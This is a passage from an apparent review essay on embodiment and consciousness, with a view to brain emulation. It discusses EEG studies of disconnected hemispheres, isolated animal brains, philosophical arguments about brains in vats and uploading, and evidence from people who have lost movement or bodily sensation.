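| Isolated cortex, after surgery versus before | 10 of 10 (p = 0.011) | 10 of 10 (p = 0.0001) |
| Opposite cortex, after surgery versus before | 9 of 10 (p = 0.18) | 5 of 10 (p = 0.11) |
| Damaged versus opposite cortex, before surgery | 6 of 10 (p = 0.82) | 7 of 10 (p = 0.04) |
| Isolated versus opposite cortex, after surgery | 9 of 10 (p = 0.002) | 10 of 10 (p < 0.0001) |

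The exponent differed more clearly between the two sides than slow-wave power did. It fell in the isolated cortex of every child and did not change consistently on the other side. Slow-wave power rose more in the isolated cortex in eight of the ten children, but in most children it also rose a little on the other side.

### Asleep in an awake child

To interpret the exponents, Colombo and colleagues compared them with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime EEG. Sleep without rapid eye movements has three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest. Before surgery, the damaged cortex had exponents between those of waking and N1. After surgery, its exponents were between those of N2 and N3. Nine of the ten exponents were then outside the healthy children's waking range, and the tenth was lower than all but one of their waking values. The opposite cortex had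 exponents closest to those of waking both before and after surgery.

The exponents were also similar to those earlier studies found under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. This comparison is looser because it relies on published results from other patients.

Activity in the isolated cortex differed from normal sleep. It had no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates in normal sleep. Its slow waves were also smaller and lasted longer than those of N2 and N3 sleep, which would make sense if the thalamus normally helps to synchronise the waves across the cortex.

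The disconnected hemisphere's sleep-like state is probably caused mainly by the loss of input from below the cortex, because the opposite hemisphere lost the same fibres between the hemispheres and stayed awake. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, an EEG study of sleep in split-brain patients, also concludes that losing the connection between the hemispheres in adulthood is not enough to make one hemisphere sleep alone.

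Experiments on animals suggest that cortex produces slow waves when it is isolated. Bayne and colleagues describe recordings from slabs of cortex that researchers had cut off from the rest of the brain but left in place. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres produced only sporadic bursts, roughly 10 to 30 seconds apart. In a slab of 30 by 20 millimetres, about the size of one fold of human cortex, the activity became a slow oscillation of roughly 1 Hz. The Milan recordings show that this pattern can persist in people for years.

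### What slow waves imply about awareness

During a slow wave, neurons across a patch of cortex fall silent together, which interrupts the long, complex exchanges of signals that many researchers think consciousness requires. But sleepers sometimes have experiences during slow-wave sleep. In three studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from non-REM sleep reported no experience on 22% to 50% of occasions. In a recent survey, the figure for slow-wave sleep (stage N3) was about 70%, so a large minority still reported something.

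Large, steep slow waves, which seem to start with arousing signals from the brainstem and thalamus, tend to accompany dreams, while smaller, shallower ones that arise within the cortex tend to accompany reports of no experience. The waves after hemispherotomy look more like the second kind and can hardly come from the brainstem. This strengthens the case against dreaming in the isolated cortex, though 19 electrodes are too few to classify the waves reliably.

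People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves, so slow waves do not always indicate unconsciousness. Scalp recordings can also miss small areas of waking activity, which electrodes inside the brain have found in some sleepwalkers and people with similar disorders. In one patient with an isolated piece of frontal lobe, however, electrodes inside the brain found long silences broken by bursts, a pattern typical of very deep anaesthesia. Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. That seems about right, because reduced awareness is a real possibility and the recordings do not rule out occasional dreams.

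### Networks that survive disconnection

Brain scans seem at first to support the idea that a disconnected hemisphere is conscious. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which usually follow changes in neural activity. Researchers call two regions functionally connected if their signals rise and fall together, and groups of such regions form networks.

For *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned two boys about three years after surgery. Signals in their two hemispheres hardly correlated. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was about 37% of the healthy average in one boy and 76% in the other. Yet the isolated hemisphere still had all six networks the team looked for, including those for vision, hearing and movement. Demertzi told Scientific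 American that one would have expected no activity or random activity there.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues in Bonn then studied more patients in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026). They looked at a network that becomes more active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. They scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy but could analyse only eight isolated hemispheres, because damage covered too much of the network in most patients. In these eight, activity in a region at the back of the network still correlated with activity in one at the front. The team found no significant difference from healthy people, though with so few hemispheres they could easily have missed one.

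In a healthy brain, some regions outside the default-mode network tend to become less active as the network becomes more active. This opposition was much weaker in the isolated hemispheres. It also weakens when people lose consciousness under anaesthesia. Bauer and colleagues take the weaker opposition to mean that if the isolated hemisphere is conscious at all, its level of consciousness may be lower than in normal waking.

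They also argue that default-mode activity is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so the isolated hemisphere meets one condition but may not meet the rest. Colombo and colleagues point out that networks of this kind persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in coma, so finding one doesn't show that anyone is aware. They add that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the default-mode network while people have vivid experiences, which suggests that an intact network may not be necessary for consciousness.

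Correlated signals may not reflect communication between neurons. In the younger of the two boys, the isolated cortex appeared to be connected with the cerebellum, although the surgeon had cut the pathways between them. The correlation disappeared when Blauwblomme and colleagues subtracted the signal from a large vein that drains both hemispheres. The networks within the isolated hemisphere remained after this correction, so blood flow doesn't explain all the correlations. But the surgery had left the main fibres inside that hemisphere intact, and slow waves travelling along them could also produce correlated signals. The scans and the EEG are therefore compatible, since a hemisphere can keep its connections and still be in a sleep-like state.

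Blauwblomme and colleagues tried to measure the level of consciousness directly. They trained a program to distinguish 26 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some deliberate behaviour, from 19 unresponsive ones, and applied it to the older boy. The program calculated a 0.65 probability that his isolated hemisphere belonged with the minimally conscious patients, and 0.96 for his healthy hemisphere. But the boy attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages, so his healthy hemisphere fitted neither of the program's two categories. We can therefore learn little from the result for his isolated hemisphere.

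A better test would be the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of the resulting EEG activity. The index has identified consciousness in patients who could not respond. The Milan and Bonn groups both recommend trying it on isolated hemispheres, though stimulating tissue prone to epilepsy carries risks.

Even a high score would be open to dispute. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020) point out in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* that researchers calibrate such measures against what people report, and a true island cannot report anything. They compare this to diagnosing fever in a bird by human standards, since 40 °C is a sign of illness in a person but normal in many birds. Bayne and colleagues replied that judgements about consciousness in animals face the same difficulty, and that an isolated hemisphere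 at least consists of the same kind of tissue as a conscious brain. Their reply is reasonably convincing for a hemisphere that used to be part of a waking brain.

### What the surgery removes besides the body

Hemispherotomy cuts the cortex off from both the body's signals and the brain's own arousal systems, so the Milan recordings can't show whether losing the body alone would put a mind to sleep. Other evidence suggests that arousal matters more. Dreamers receive little from their senses and can hardly move, but their cortex remains connected to the thalamus and brainstem, and they have vivid experiences. Some people with almost total paralysis but intact brains also remain conscious.

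The tissue was also diseased, and its exponent was already somewhat low before surgery, perhaps because of scarring or malformation. Disease alone can't explain the further drop in all ten children, and the slabs of animal cortex produced slow waves without epilepsy. Still, healthy human cortex might respond differently to isolation, which can't be tested because no one would perform this surgery on a healthy person.

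A whole-brain emulation would include the thalamus and brainstem. Bayne and colleagues raise the open question of whether these structures' contribution to consciousness is causal (they help produce it) or constitutive (they are part of it). If it is causal, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace it, and an isolated hemisphere could perhaps wake up. If it is constitutive, no isolated hemisphere could be conscious, but a whole brain without a body still could. The Milan result does not count against whole-brain emulation on either view. It is a stronger reason for caution about models of the cortex alone, like the existing models of mouse visual cortex, because their makers would have to supply the missing arousal signals.

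However, a model could contain every neuron in the brainstem, correctly wired, and still leave its cortex producing slow waves. The brainstem's arousal systems work largely by releasing chemicals that change how easily cortical neurons fire, and the minimal criteria for a brain emulation don't require a model to represent these chemicals. Schons's stricter standard would, because it includes interacting chemical signalling systems.

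With an accurate emulation, researchers could switch off every signal from the body while leaving the arousal systems running, then do the reverse, and see which change produced slow waves, which surgeons can't do. But a waking pattern would be weaker evidence of consciousness in an emulation than in a disconnected hemisphere. Bayne and colleagues' reply depends on the shared tissue, and they mention silicon-based AI as a case where that assurance is missing. An accurate emulation would reproduce the brain's waking EEG whether or not the emulation was conscious.

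## Brains kept alive outside the body

Since the 1960s, researchers have kept whole animal brains alive by using a machine or another animal to replace their normal blood supply. Unlike an isolated hemisphere, a whole brain keeps its thalamus and brainstem, so it should be a better guide to what the body itself contributes. But the experiments are hard to interpret because in most of them the animal was under anaesthetic, the brain had gone without blood for hours, or nerves still connected it to a face or a body.

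### White's isolated brains

Robert White, a neurosurgeon in Cleveland, and his team isolated the brains of rhesus monkeys in the early 1960s. According to TIME's *Neurophysiology*, they took the brain out of the skull and kept only small bits of bone. VICE's *Chilled Monkey Brains* reports that the first brain got its blood from a second, drugged monkey, whose lungs, liver, kidneys and glands replaced those of the lost body. *The isolation and transplantation of the brain* (1996), a historical review, reports that the team also used mechanical pumps.

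The monkey brains kept some electrical activity. Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, call the activity in such experiments rudimentary and markedly suppressed, and say the monkey studies did not quantify it. Like disconnected hemispheres, the brains had no way to show whether they were conscious.

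In 1965 White grafted the brains of six dogs into the necks of six others and joined them to the host's carotid artery and jugular vein. The dogs lived for six hours to two days, according to Lamba, Holsgrove and Broekman (2016), in *The history of head transplantation*. White recorded the EEG continuously and measured how much oxygen and glucose the grafted brains consumed, which suggested that their metabolism was working well. In the mid-1980s Rodolfo Llinás, a neuroscientist in New York, cooled the brain of a young guinea pig, removed it and kept it alive without a host, in a tank of fluid, for about the length of a working day, according to Popular Science (2012).

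### Monkey heads on other monkeys' bodies

White came to think that transplanting a bare brain would be pointless for a human patient, because the nerves would not grow back and the brain could neither sense anything nor act. A transplanted head would keep its cranial nerves, which serve the eyes, ears, face and mouth. In *Cephalic exchange transplantation in the monkey*, White, Wolin and colleagues (1971) used eight rhesus monkeys to make four pairings of one animal's head with another's body. Blood flowed between the head and body, but the spinal cord stayed cut. A ventilator worked the lungs, and an infused drug kept up the blood pressure.

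The team anaesthetised the monkeys for the operation but did not suppress their brain activity afterwards. Within three to four hours, each head was trying to chew or swallow food, following people with its eyes and biting when something touched its mouth. The EEG settled into a waking pattern. The heads survived for 6 to 36 hours. Blood loss was one of the main limits, because the tubes joining the vessels required an anti-clotting drug. Lamba and colleagues mention deaths at nine days, which doesn't fit White's own figures.

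So a monkey's head could be awake on a body that it could neither feel nor move, though sensation from the face may have helped keep it awake. In a discussion printed with the 1971 paper, White attributed the waking EEG to the fifth cranial nerve, which carries a great deal of sensation from the face. In earlier experiments, the physiologist H. W. Magoun had cut animals' brainstems, and the animals often seemed to be asleep afterward. White contrasted his monkeys with these animals, whose sleep he thought was due to surgical shock. The session's chairman, who had worked with Magoun, replied that those animals had not been so different, and that one had bitten him. Nobody in the discussion could say what would have happened to White's monkeys if they had lost sensation in their faces as well.

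### Pig brains four hours after death

In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had restored circulation in pigs' brains four hours after death. They removed each brain from its skull and connected its arteries to a system called BrainEx for six hours. According to *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, the system had a pump, a pulse generator, gas mixers and a filter for the circulating fluid, and ran at normal body temperature. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* likens it to an artificial lung combined with a dialysis machine. The fluid contained haemoglobin to carry oxygen, but no blood cells, and included agents to prevent clotting and cell death.

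Fluid flowed again through the small vessels, which responded to stimulation, and neurons resumed their metabolism. A few neurons that the team tested separately still had working synapses. But the electrocorticogram, a recording from electrodes on the brain's surface, stayed flat, so the cells were working without the coordinated activity that neurologists look for in a living brain.

This study can't show that losing its body makes a brain fall silent. These brains had gone four hours without blood flow, and the fluid may also have suppressed their activity. Shariff and colleagues point out that nobody measured how much of the silence came from the fluid's composition and how much from artificial circulation itself.

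Later work included one of the missing organs, the liver. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes experiments on 27 pig brains outside the body, using a method developed on 20 other pigs. A machine with an oxygenator, a heater and a filter circulated a fluid based on whole blood at 37 °C. In some experiments, the researchers added a liver to the circuit, which helped preserve both the neurons and the electrical activity of the cortex. The liver evidently supplied or removed something that the machine did not. *The Applications and Future Prospects of Organ Medicine*, a 2026 review, says this kind of perfusion restored "signs of consciousness", which is a much stronger claim than evidence of electrical activity supports.

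### A pump in place of the heart

Shariff and colleagues wanted to control the brain's blood supply without disturbing its activity. Their main results come from two pigs, weighing 25 and 35 kg. Surgeons left the brain in the head, clamped the large vessels in the chest and put tourniquets on the forelegs, so that a pump supplied the head and very little else. They apparently left the nerves intact, so signals could still pass between the brain and a body that was losing its circulation.

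Before switching to the pump, the team recorded each pig's pulse for five to ten minutes. They programmed the pump to produce a similar pulse, because blood vessels and some brain cells respond to the rhythm of the heartbeat. The blood, mostly the pig's own with some from other pigs, passed through an oxygenator and a heat exchanger. The pump ran for up to five hours.

Electrodes on the surface of the brain and deep inside it showed little or no change in any frequency band, apart from electrical noise in one pig. Unlike the BrainEx brains, these brains had never gone long without blood, which is probably the main reason for the better result.

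The pigs were under general anaesthesia throughout. For the recordings, the team switched from isoflurane to a mixture containing ketamine, which dampens brain activity less. They judged the recordings essentially indistinguishable from those of awake people, except for patterns that occur with open eyes. If an anaesthetised pig and an awake person produce such similar recordings, this kind of recording is a poor guide to consciousness. The pigs may have had experiences, since people under ketamine sometimes do, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

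### What the machines replaced

A living body does much more for the brain than pump blood through it. The experimenters had to replace each of these functions or do without it for a few hours.

| What the brain needs | How a body provides it | What the experimenters used |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Lungs and red blood cells | An oxygenator; in BrainEx, a fluid containing haemoglobin |
| Glucose | The brain and several glands regulate its level in the blood | In the 2023 pigs, their own and donor blood, which the team tested every 15 minutes |
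| Stable temperature | Regulation of the whole body | A heat exchanger or heater |
| Blood pressure | The heart and vessels, under nervous control | A pump; in White's monkey heads, another monkey's heart and a drug |
| Hormones | Glands, many of which the brain controls | Whatever the blood already contained, or another animal's glands |
| Waste removal | Lungs, kidneys and liver | The oxygenator for carbon dioxide; in BrainEx, a filter similar to a dialysis machine |

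The experiments replaced the body's hormones less well than its other functions. When White used another animal to sustain a brain, that animal's glands kept working, but none of the machines could release a hormone in response to the brain. The 2023 pigs also received up to 1.6 litres of donor blood in four hours, which probably helped keep their blood chemistry stable but would be hard to continue for months.

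### From a vat to a body

Philosophers have long imagined a brain in a vat of nutrients, with a supercomputer sending it the same electrical signals that it would receive in a body. They usually assume that its experiences would be the same as before. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, ask what such a vat would have to do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain generates most of its activity itself, instead of waiting for stimulation.
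2. This activity depends on large supplies from the body, which has to keep adjusting them.
3. The brain also helps to regulate the body and keep it alive, and for this an animal must sense its surroundings and move in them.
4. An animal therefore meets the world on terms that its own activity partly sets, and no one could run its brain just by feeding in signals.
5. So any vat that worked would have to be a substitute body, which regulates the brain and which the brain regulates in turn.

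The physiology behind the second step is well established. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen. When neurons in one area become more active, blood flow to that area rises. The brain can also raise blood glucose by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenalin, and the cortisol then acts on the brain to control further release. A constant drip of nutrients would fail because the brain's needs change with its activity.

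Supplying the senses would be just as difficult. To imitate sight, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with eye movements that the brain had started. Muscles would be no easier to imitate. Cosmelli and Thompson describe research on the sea slug *Aplysia*, whose feeding muscles respond slowly and in ways that depend on their recent activity. The nervous system sends variable commands, which the muscles help turn into useful movement. A vat that treated muscles as passive motors would send the brain the wrong sensations.

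Their account of the self is more speculative. They draw on the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, who both think that a minimal sense of self arises from the brain's constant monitoring and regulation of the body. If so, a brain could lose this sense in a vat that kept its cells healthy but interrupted that monitoring and regulation. None of the isolated-brain experiments tested this.

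The 2023 pig study suggests that a brain can go for several hours without some of the loops through which it controls its own life support, even if it would need them all in the long run. The pump followed a pulse that the team had recorded in advance, and people adjusted the oxygen about once an hour. The brain had little control over either, yet its electrical activity barely changed for five hours. This doesn't refute Cosmelli and Thompson, because the brain's own vessels were intact and could still direct blood to the areas that needed it, and the pigs were unconscious, or at least unresponsive.

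### A demanding vat, or part of the mind?

The usual view is that the argument shows only that the mind needs a great deal from the body, not that the body is part of the mind. Maiese (2011), in *The essential embodiment thesis*, sums up this view as the claim that neural activity depends on the body only "instrumentally". Cosmelli and Thompson go further, arguing that if the brain processes behind consciousness could not occur without a body, we would have reason to think the body is part of the mind.

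That step is doubtful, because something can be indispensable to a process and closely coupled to it without being part of it. A computer's processor can't run for long without a power supply that responds to its changing load and a fan that speeds up as it gets hot. The processor and these components affect each other, but few people would say that the fan does part of the arithmetic.

Cosmelli and Thompson reply that engineers can tell which part of a computer does the arithmetic because they designed it, but nobody has a criterion for separating the causes of consciousness from its constituents. The philosopher Ned Block has suggested using "core" for the brain activity that distinguishes one conscious state from another, and treating the rest as enabling conditions. But in a living animal, any change in the neurons also changes blood flow, hormones and much else. If an experimenter switched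 consciousness off by altering neurons, we could not be sure that the neurons alone had made the difference.

This reply weakens the claim that the brain is enough, but if we can't yet separate causes from constituents, we can't say that the body is a constituent either. Cosmelli and Thompson partly accept this, since they call their conclusion a null hypothesis, an assumption to keep until evidence overturns it. Someone who instead assumed that the brain is enough unless shown otherwise could accept all their physiological claims without changing that view. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2012) later asked whether the body belongs to the "minimal realizing system" for consciousness, roughly the smallest system whose activity is enough for it. Finding how much a vat must do to keep a brain working normally doesn't answer that question.

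Even if their hypothesis were true, it would also leave open the "hard problem" of why physical processes come with experience at all. In *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, Rupert doubts that closer attention to the body makes any progress on this problem. It is as hard to see why neurons and adrenal glands together should produce experience as why neurons alone should.

The argument does establish that the brain depends causally on a body in ways that are hard to replace. It also rules out the simplest version of the thought experiment, in which a computer sends signals to the brain's nerve endings and a nutrient bath keeps it alive. Cosmelli and Thompson would accept a substitute body, even an artificial one, as long as it and the brain regulated each other. An emulation might be able to have such a body.

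### A body made of software

Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that uploading would change a person's embodiment but could not abolish it. They assume that emulation works and that the emulated person has experiences, so their argument isn't evidence for either. In their account, a natural body both sustains the brain and connects it to the world. An emulation would not need a body to supply oxygen or nutrients, but it would still need one to connect it to the world. That body could be a robot or a simulated figure in a simulated place.

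Their main reason is that the brain's circuits for sensing and movement are closely interconnected with those for planning, attention and imagery. They add that even abstract thought draws on bodily experience, as when we say prices "go up", like the level of water in a glass. People also adapt quickly to new bodies. When someone steers a robot while seeing through its camera and an experimenter threatens to drop the robot off a cliff, the person's skin reacts as if they were in danger.

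This shows that an emulation would need the brain circuits that deal with a body, though it doesn't quite show that a body must always be attached to them. An accurate emulation would copy those circuits, and people use them to walk and talk in dreams while lying still. The deficits that people and animals often develop after losing sensation or movement are a better argument for a permanent body.

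Linssen and Lemmens dismiss the body's sustaining function rather quickly. For Cosmelli and Thompson, a sense of self depends on the work of keeping a body alive, so an emulated brain with a robot's eyes and hands would still lack something. The natural reply is that software can simulate that work too. If something frightened an emulated person, the model brain would send its alarm signal, the program would raise the level of cortisol in a simulated bloodstream, and the cortisol would alter the model neurons much as it alters real ones. The program would have to reproduce everything about the body that affects neurons, including nerve signals, hormones, temperature and oxygen. Nobody has done this, and it is a far bigger job than adding a virtual body with joints and muscles, but it is a problem of detail and computing power.

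Sensory input is in one respect easier to simulate for an emulation than for a living brain in a vat, because a program can pause the brain model until the body model has worked out what the eyes should see next. Eon's simulated fly similarly alternates between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. An emulation with a robot body would have to keep up with real time, because the outside world doesn't pause. Linssen and Lemmens note that even a short delay between an action and its result can spoil the sense of being present in an artificial body.

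Even if the software gave every model neuron the input it would have received in a living body, Cosmelli and Thompson could still object that nothing was being kept alive. They require the brain and its vat to regulate a real flow of matter and energy, and simulated glucose supplies no energy. If the simulated heart stopped, the computer would keep running, and an operator could restart the person from a saved copy. A functionalist would answer that the right pattern of mutual regulation is enough. Engineers could narrow the gap by making the emulation manage its own electricity and cooling, but its chips would still not rebuild themselves as living cells do. Whether that matters depends on whether metabolism itself is important to consciousness. The isolated-brain experiments can't settle this, because every brain in them was made of living cells.

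A separate dispute is over whose mind the emulation would be. Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, thinks this is the real conflict between uploading and embodied theories of mind, and that consciousness in machines is secondary. Uploading assumes, as Moravec did, that a person survives if the pattern does. Embodied theories imply that a mind's identity depends on the details of what it is physically made of. Suppose a technician moves a running emulation to new hardware overnight. For Linssen and Lemmens, the same person wakes up, because the choice of chip doesn't matter and only the loss of the data would be death. On the view Cappuccio attributes to embodied theories, someone else might wake up, even if the simulated body was perfect and the person noticed nothing. He asks whether those theories can prove this. They would at least have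 to explain why people survive the steady replacement of the molecules in their bodies but might not survive a change of computer.

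## People who have lost movement or bodily sensation

White's monkeys could follow people with their eyes, but human patients can also say whether they feel different. Some have lost movement, others sensation, and others the automatic responses of the heart, glands and blood vessels. Few people lose all of these together, so comparing patients gives some idea of which bodily signals a mind can do without.

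### What each condition takes away

| Condition | Mainly lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-in syndrome | Speech and nearly all voluntary movement | Hearing, usually some eye movement, and often bodily sensation; the vagus nerve; hormones |
| High spinal cord injury | Movement and sensation below the neck or upper chest, and much of the brain's control over automatic responses there | Sensation and movement in the head; the vagus nerve; hormones |
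| Ian Waterman's nerve disease | Touch and the sense of limb position below the neck | Movement, temperature, muscle fatigue and some pain; the senses of the head; the vagus nerve; hormones |
| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic responses, such as a faster heartbeat | Voluntary movement and the ordinary senses; hormones |

The vagus nerve runs from the brainstem to the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord. A person with a broken neck may therefore feel nothing below the shoulders while their brain still receives signals from those organs. Hormones also reach the brain through the blood, even when nerves are damaged. Pure autonomic failure mainly removes the bodily change itself. If a frightened person's heart does not speed up, the brain has no faster heartbeat to sense.

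### Life without movement

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the front of the pons, a part of the brainstem that carries commands to the muscles. In the classic form, patients can blink or move their eyes up and down, and they use these movements to spell out words in code. *Locked‐in syndrome* (Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues, 2024) describes consciousness and cognitive abilities as preserved. Patients with the incomplete form can make some other movements, while those with the total form cannot even move their eyes.

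For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 answered enough questions for the analysis. These 65 rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. The team counted the 47 who gave a rating of 0 or above as happy, and their median rating was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

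The 72% who were happy probably make the condition look better than it is. If none of the 103 people missing from the analysis were happy, only 28% of all 168 were. Patients who skipped the questions on quality of life had more pain than those who answered them. Carers helped with the answers, and some patients may not have wanted to seem miserable in front of them. Many were also no longer completely locked in, since 55% had recovered some speech and 70% some movement in their limbs. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped.

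People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died sooner. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) compared the same 39 patients in 2007 and 2013. Nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to the review *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation, and Their Implications for Well-Being*. This makes adaptation more plausible, though the follow-up included only people who survived until 2013.

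These biases matter much less to the question of whether a mind survives losing movement. Patients who compare the present with the worst year of their lives are using memory and judgement, whether or not they are happy. A few clear cases would be enough to show that a mind can survive, and there are many. But the survey did not test whether patients think differently than they did before losing movement, and patients with the total form could not have answered it.

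Most locked-in patients have lost much more movement than sensation. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain. Studying these patients therefore can't show what would happen to someone who felt nothing from their body.

### Emotion after spinal cord injury

In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of changes in the body. On this view, people feel afraid because they sense their heart pounding and their hands shaking. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected that cats still behaved emotionally after losing the whole sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for emergencies. However, the cats' behavior doesn't show whether their emotions felt the same as before.

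For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries, five at each of five levels from the neck to the base of the spine. He asked them to compare their feelings before and after the injury.

| Feeling | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
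| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |

Fear had weakened in all ten men with injuries to the neck or upper chest, but in none of the five with injuries at the base of the spine. One man dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he could hardly reach it. He managed to put it out, and was surprised that he hadn't felt afraid. Another still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would take advantage of him if he didn't, but he called this "a mental kind of anger".

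Sentimentality grew stronger, which doesn't fit the idea that losing bodily signals simply weakens emotion. The men cried more easily and more often felt a lump in the throat. Tears and the throat depend on cranial nerves, which the injury had spared, so the men could still feel sentimentality in their bodies, but that doesn't explain why it increased. Hohmann suggested that they were mildly depressed, or that adjusting to the injury had made them more sensitive to feelings.

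Hohmann was paraplegic himself and already expected to find weaker emotion. He thought his disability made the men more honest with him, and some admitted that they had given false answers to an earlier, able-bodied interviewer. But the men may also have sensed what he expected. He asked them for a particularly notable experience from before the injury and then a comparable one from after it, so the earlier event may often have been more intense. And the three men injured highest on the spinal cord can't have had complete injuries, because a complete injury that high would have stopped their breathing.

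Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings*, repeated the comparison with 37 patients. They asked each patient for two experiences that had similar causes and had mattered equally to the patient. The patients then marked the statements on a list that applied. Some statements described bodily signs, such as shaking hands, and others described thoughts and wishes, such as wanting comfort.

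Twenty-three patients could recall comparable experiences of fear from before and after their injury. Their average score for the mental side of fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the score for bodily signs stayed at 7.6. Anger did not change significantly on either measure. All the patients also rated how their emotions had changed in strength, duration, frequency and speed of onset. The average rating indicated more emotion after injury on 18 of the 20 scales, and on 16 among patients with neck injuries.

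The bodily scores may have held up partly because some patients had phantom feelings in parts of the body that could no longer send signals to the brain. Patients with higher injuries did report fewer bodily signs of fear, but their mental scores were no lower.

The newer study has its own weaknesses. Some of the patients had only partial injuries, and the interviewers always asked about recent experiences in the morning and older ones after lunch. The programme exhausted some patients, so tiredness or fading memory could have lowered the scores for the period before injury, making emotion seem to have increased afterwards. When the team explained at the end that, according to most theories, bodily signals strengthen emotion, about a fifth of the patients changed their minds about their own feelings. Bermond and colleagues use this to argue that Hohmann could have influenced his patients,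 but it also casts doubt on the ratings in their own study.

Later research hasn't settled the disagreement. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional faces as well as healthy people did, but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and anger-provoking scenes. Bermond and colleagues may be right that the two older studies conflict less than they seem to. Hohmann's patients could still be afraid or angry, but with much less shaking and heat. They considered that a weaker emotion, while the patients in the 1991 study mostly did not.

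### Movement without touch or position sense

Ian Waterman, whom researchers call IW, was 19 when an illness that began with a viral infection destroyed the nerve fibres for touch and limb position below his neck. His motor nerves still worked, but at first he couldn't control his movements because he couldn't feel where his limbs were. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference in Parkinson's disease* describes how he learned to control them using sight and mental images. He has to think about every action, even sitting, and a head cold can send him to bed because he can't concentrate well enough to move.

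His loss of sensation is severe but not total. Signals from the internal organs travel mostly in smaller fibres, which the disease seems to have largely spared. Many accounts say he feels pain normally, but *The importance of visual control and biomechanics in the regulation of gesture-speech synchrony* cites later findings that his sense of pain and deep touch is impaired.

A second patient, GL, lost touch and position sense from the mouth down, including the feedback from her neck muscles that Waterman still has. She never walked unaided again, according to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements in humans*. Both patients took part in demanding experiments into their sixties. One of these experiments, reported in *Somatosensory Loss Influences the Adoption of Self-Centered Versus Decentered Perspectives*, linked the loss of bodily sensation to a change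 in the spatial perspective people adopt.

Waterman's disease left him able to reason, but he must watch his body and concentrate in order to move it. An emulated person whose simulated body sent no position signals might also learn to move this way, which would leave them less attention for anything else, even if the simulated muscles worked perfectly.

### Decisions without bodily responses

According to Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, bodily reactions help people make decisions. Suppose you are considering a choice that once turned out badly. Under the hypothesis, your body reacts, perhaps with a faster heartbeat or a tight stomach. Your brain senses the reaction, and the resulting unease helps steer you away before you have weighed the pros and cons. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, quotes Damasio's example of a squirrel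 that sees a cat, is "jolted by the body state" and runs. James thought people need bodily signals to feel emotion, whereas Damasio's hypothesis is mainly about how those signals affect choices.

A common test is the Iowa gambling task, in which players pick cards from four decks without knowing the odds. In the standard version, a player who draws ten cards from a bad deck wins $1,000 but loses $1,250, while ten from a good deck win $500 but lose $250. Most people gradually move to the good decks. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead and above the eyes, often keep choosing badly, and their bodily responses are also blunted. According to the hypothesis, the missing responses help to explain the bad choices, but the brain damage could have caused both separately.

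Pure autonomic failure helps separate these explanations because it mainly damages nerves outside the brain. Patients' blood pressure falls when they stand up, and many faint repeatedly. Some can still hold a job, like the eleven patients in *Relationships Between Cardiovascular Autonomic Profile and Work Ability in Patients With Pure Autonomic Failure*.

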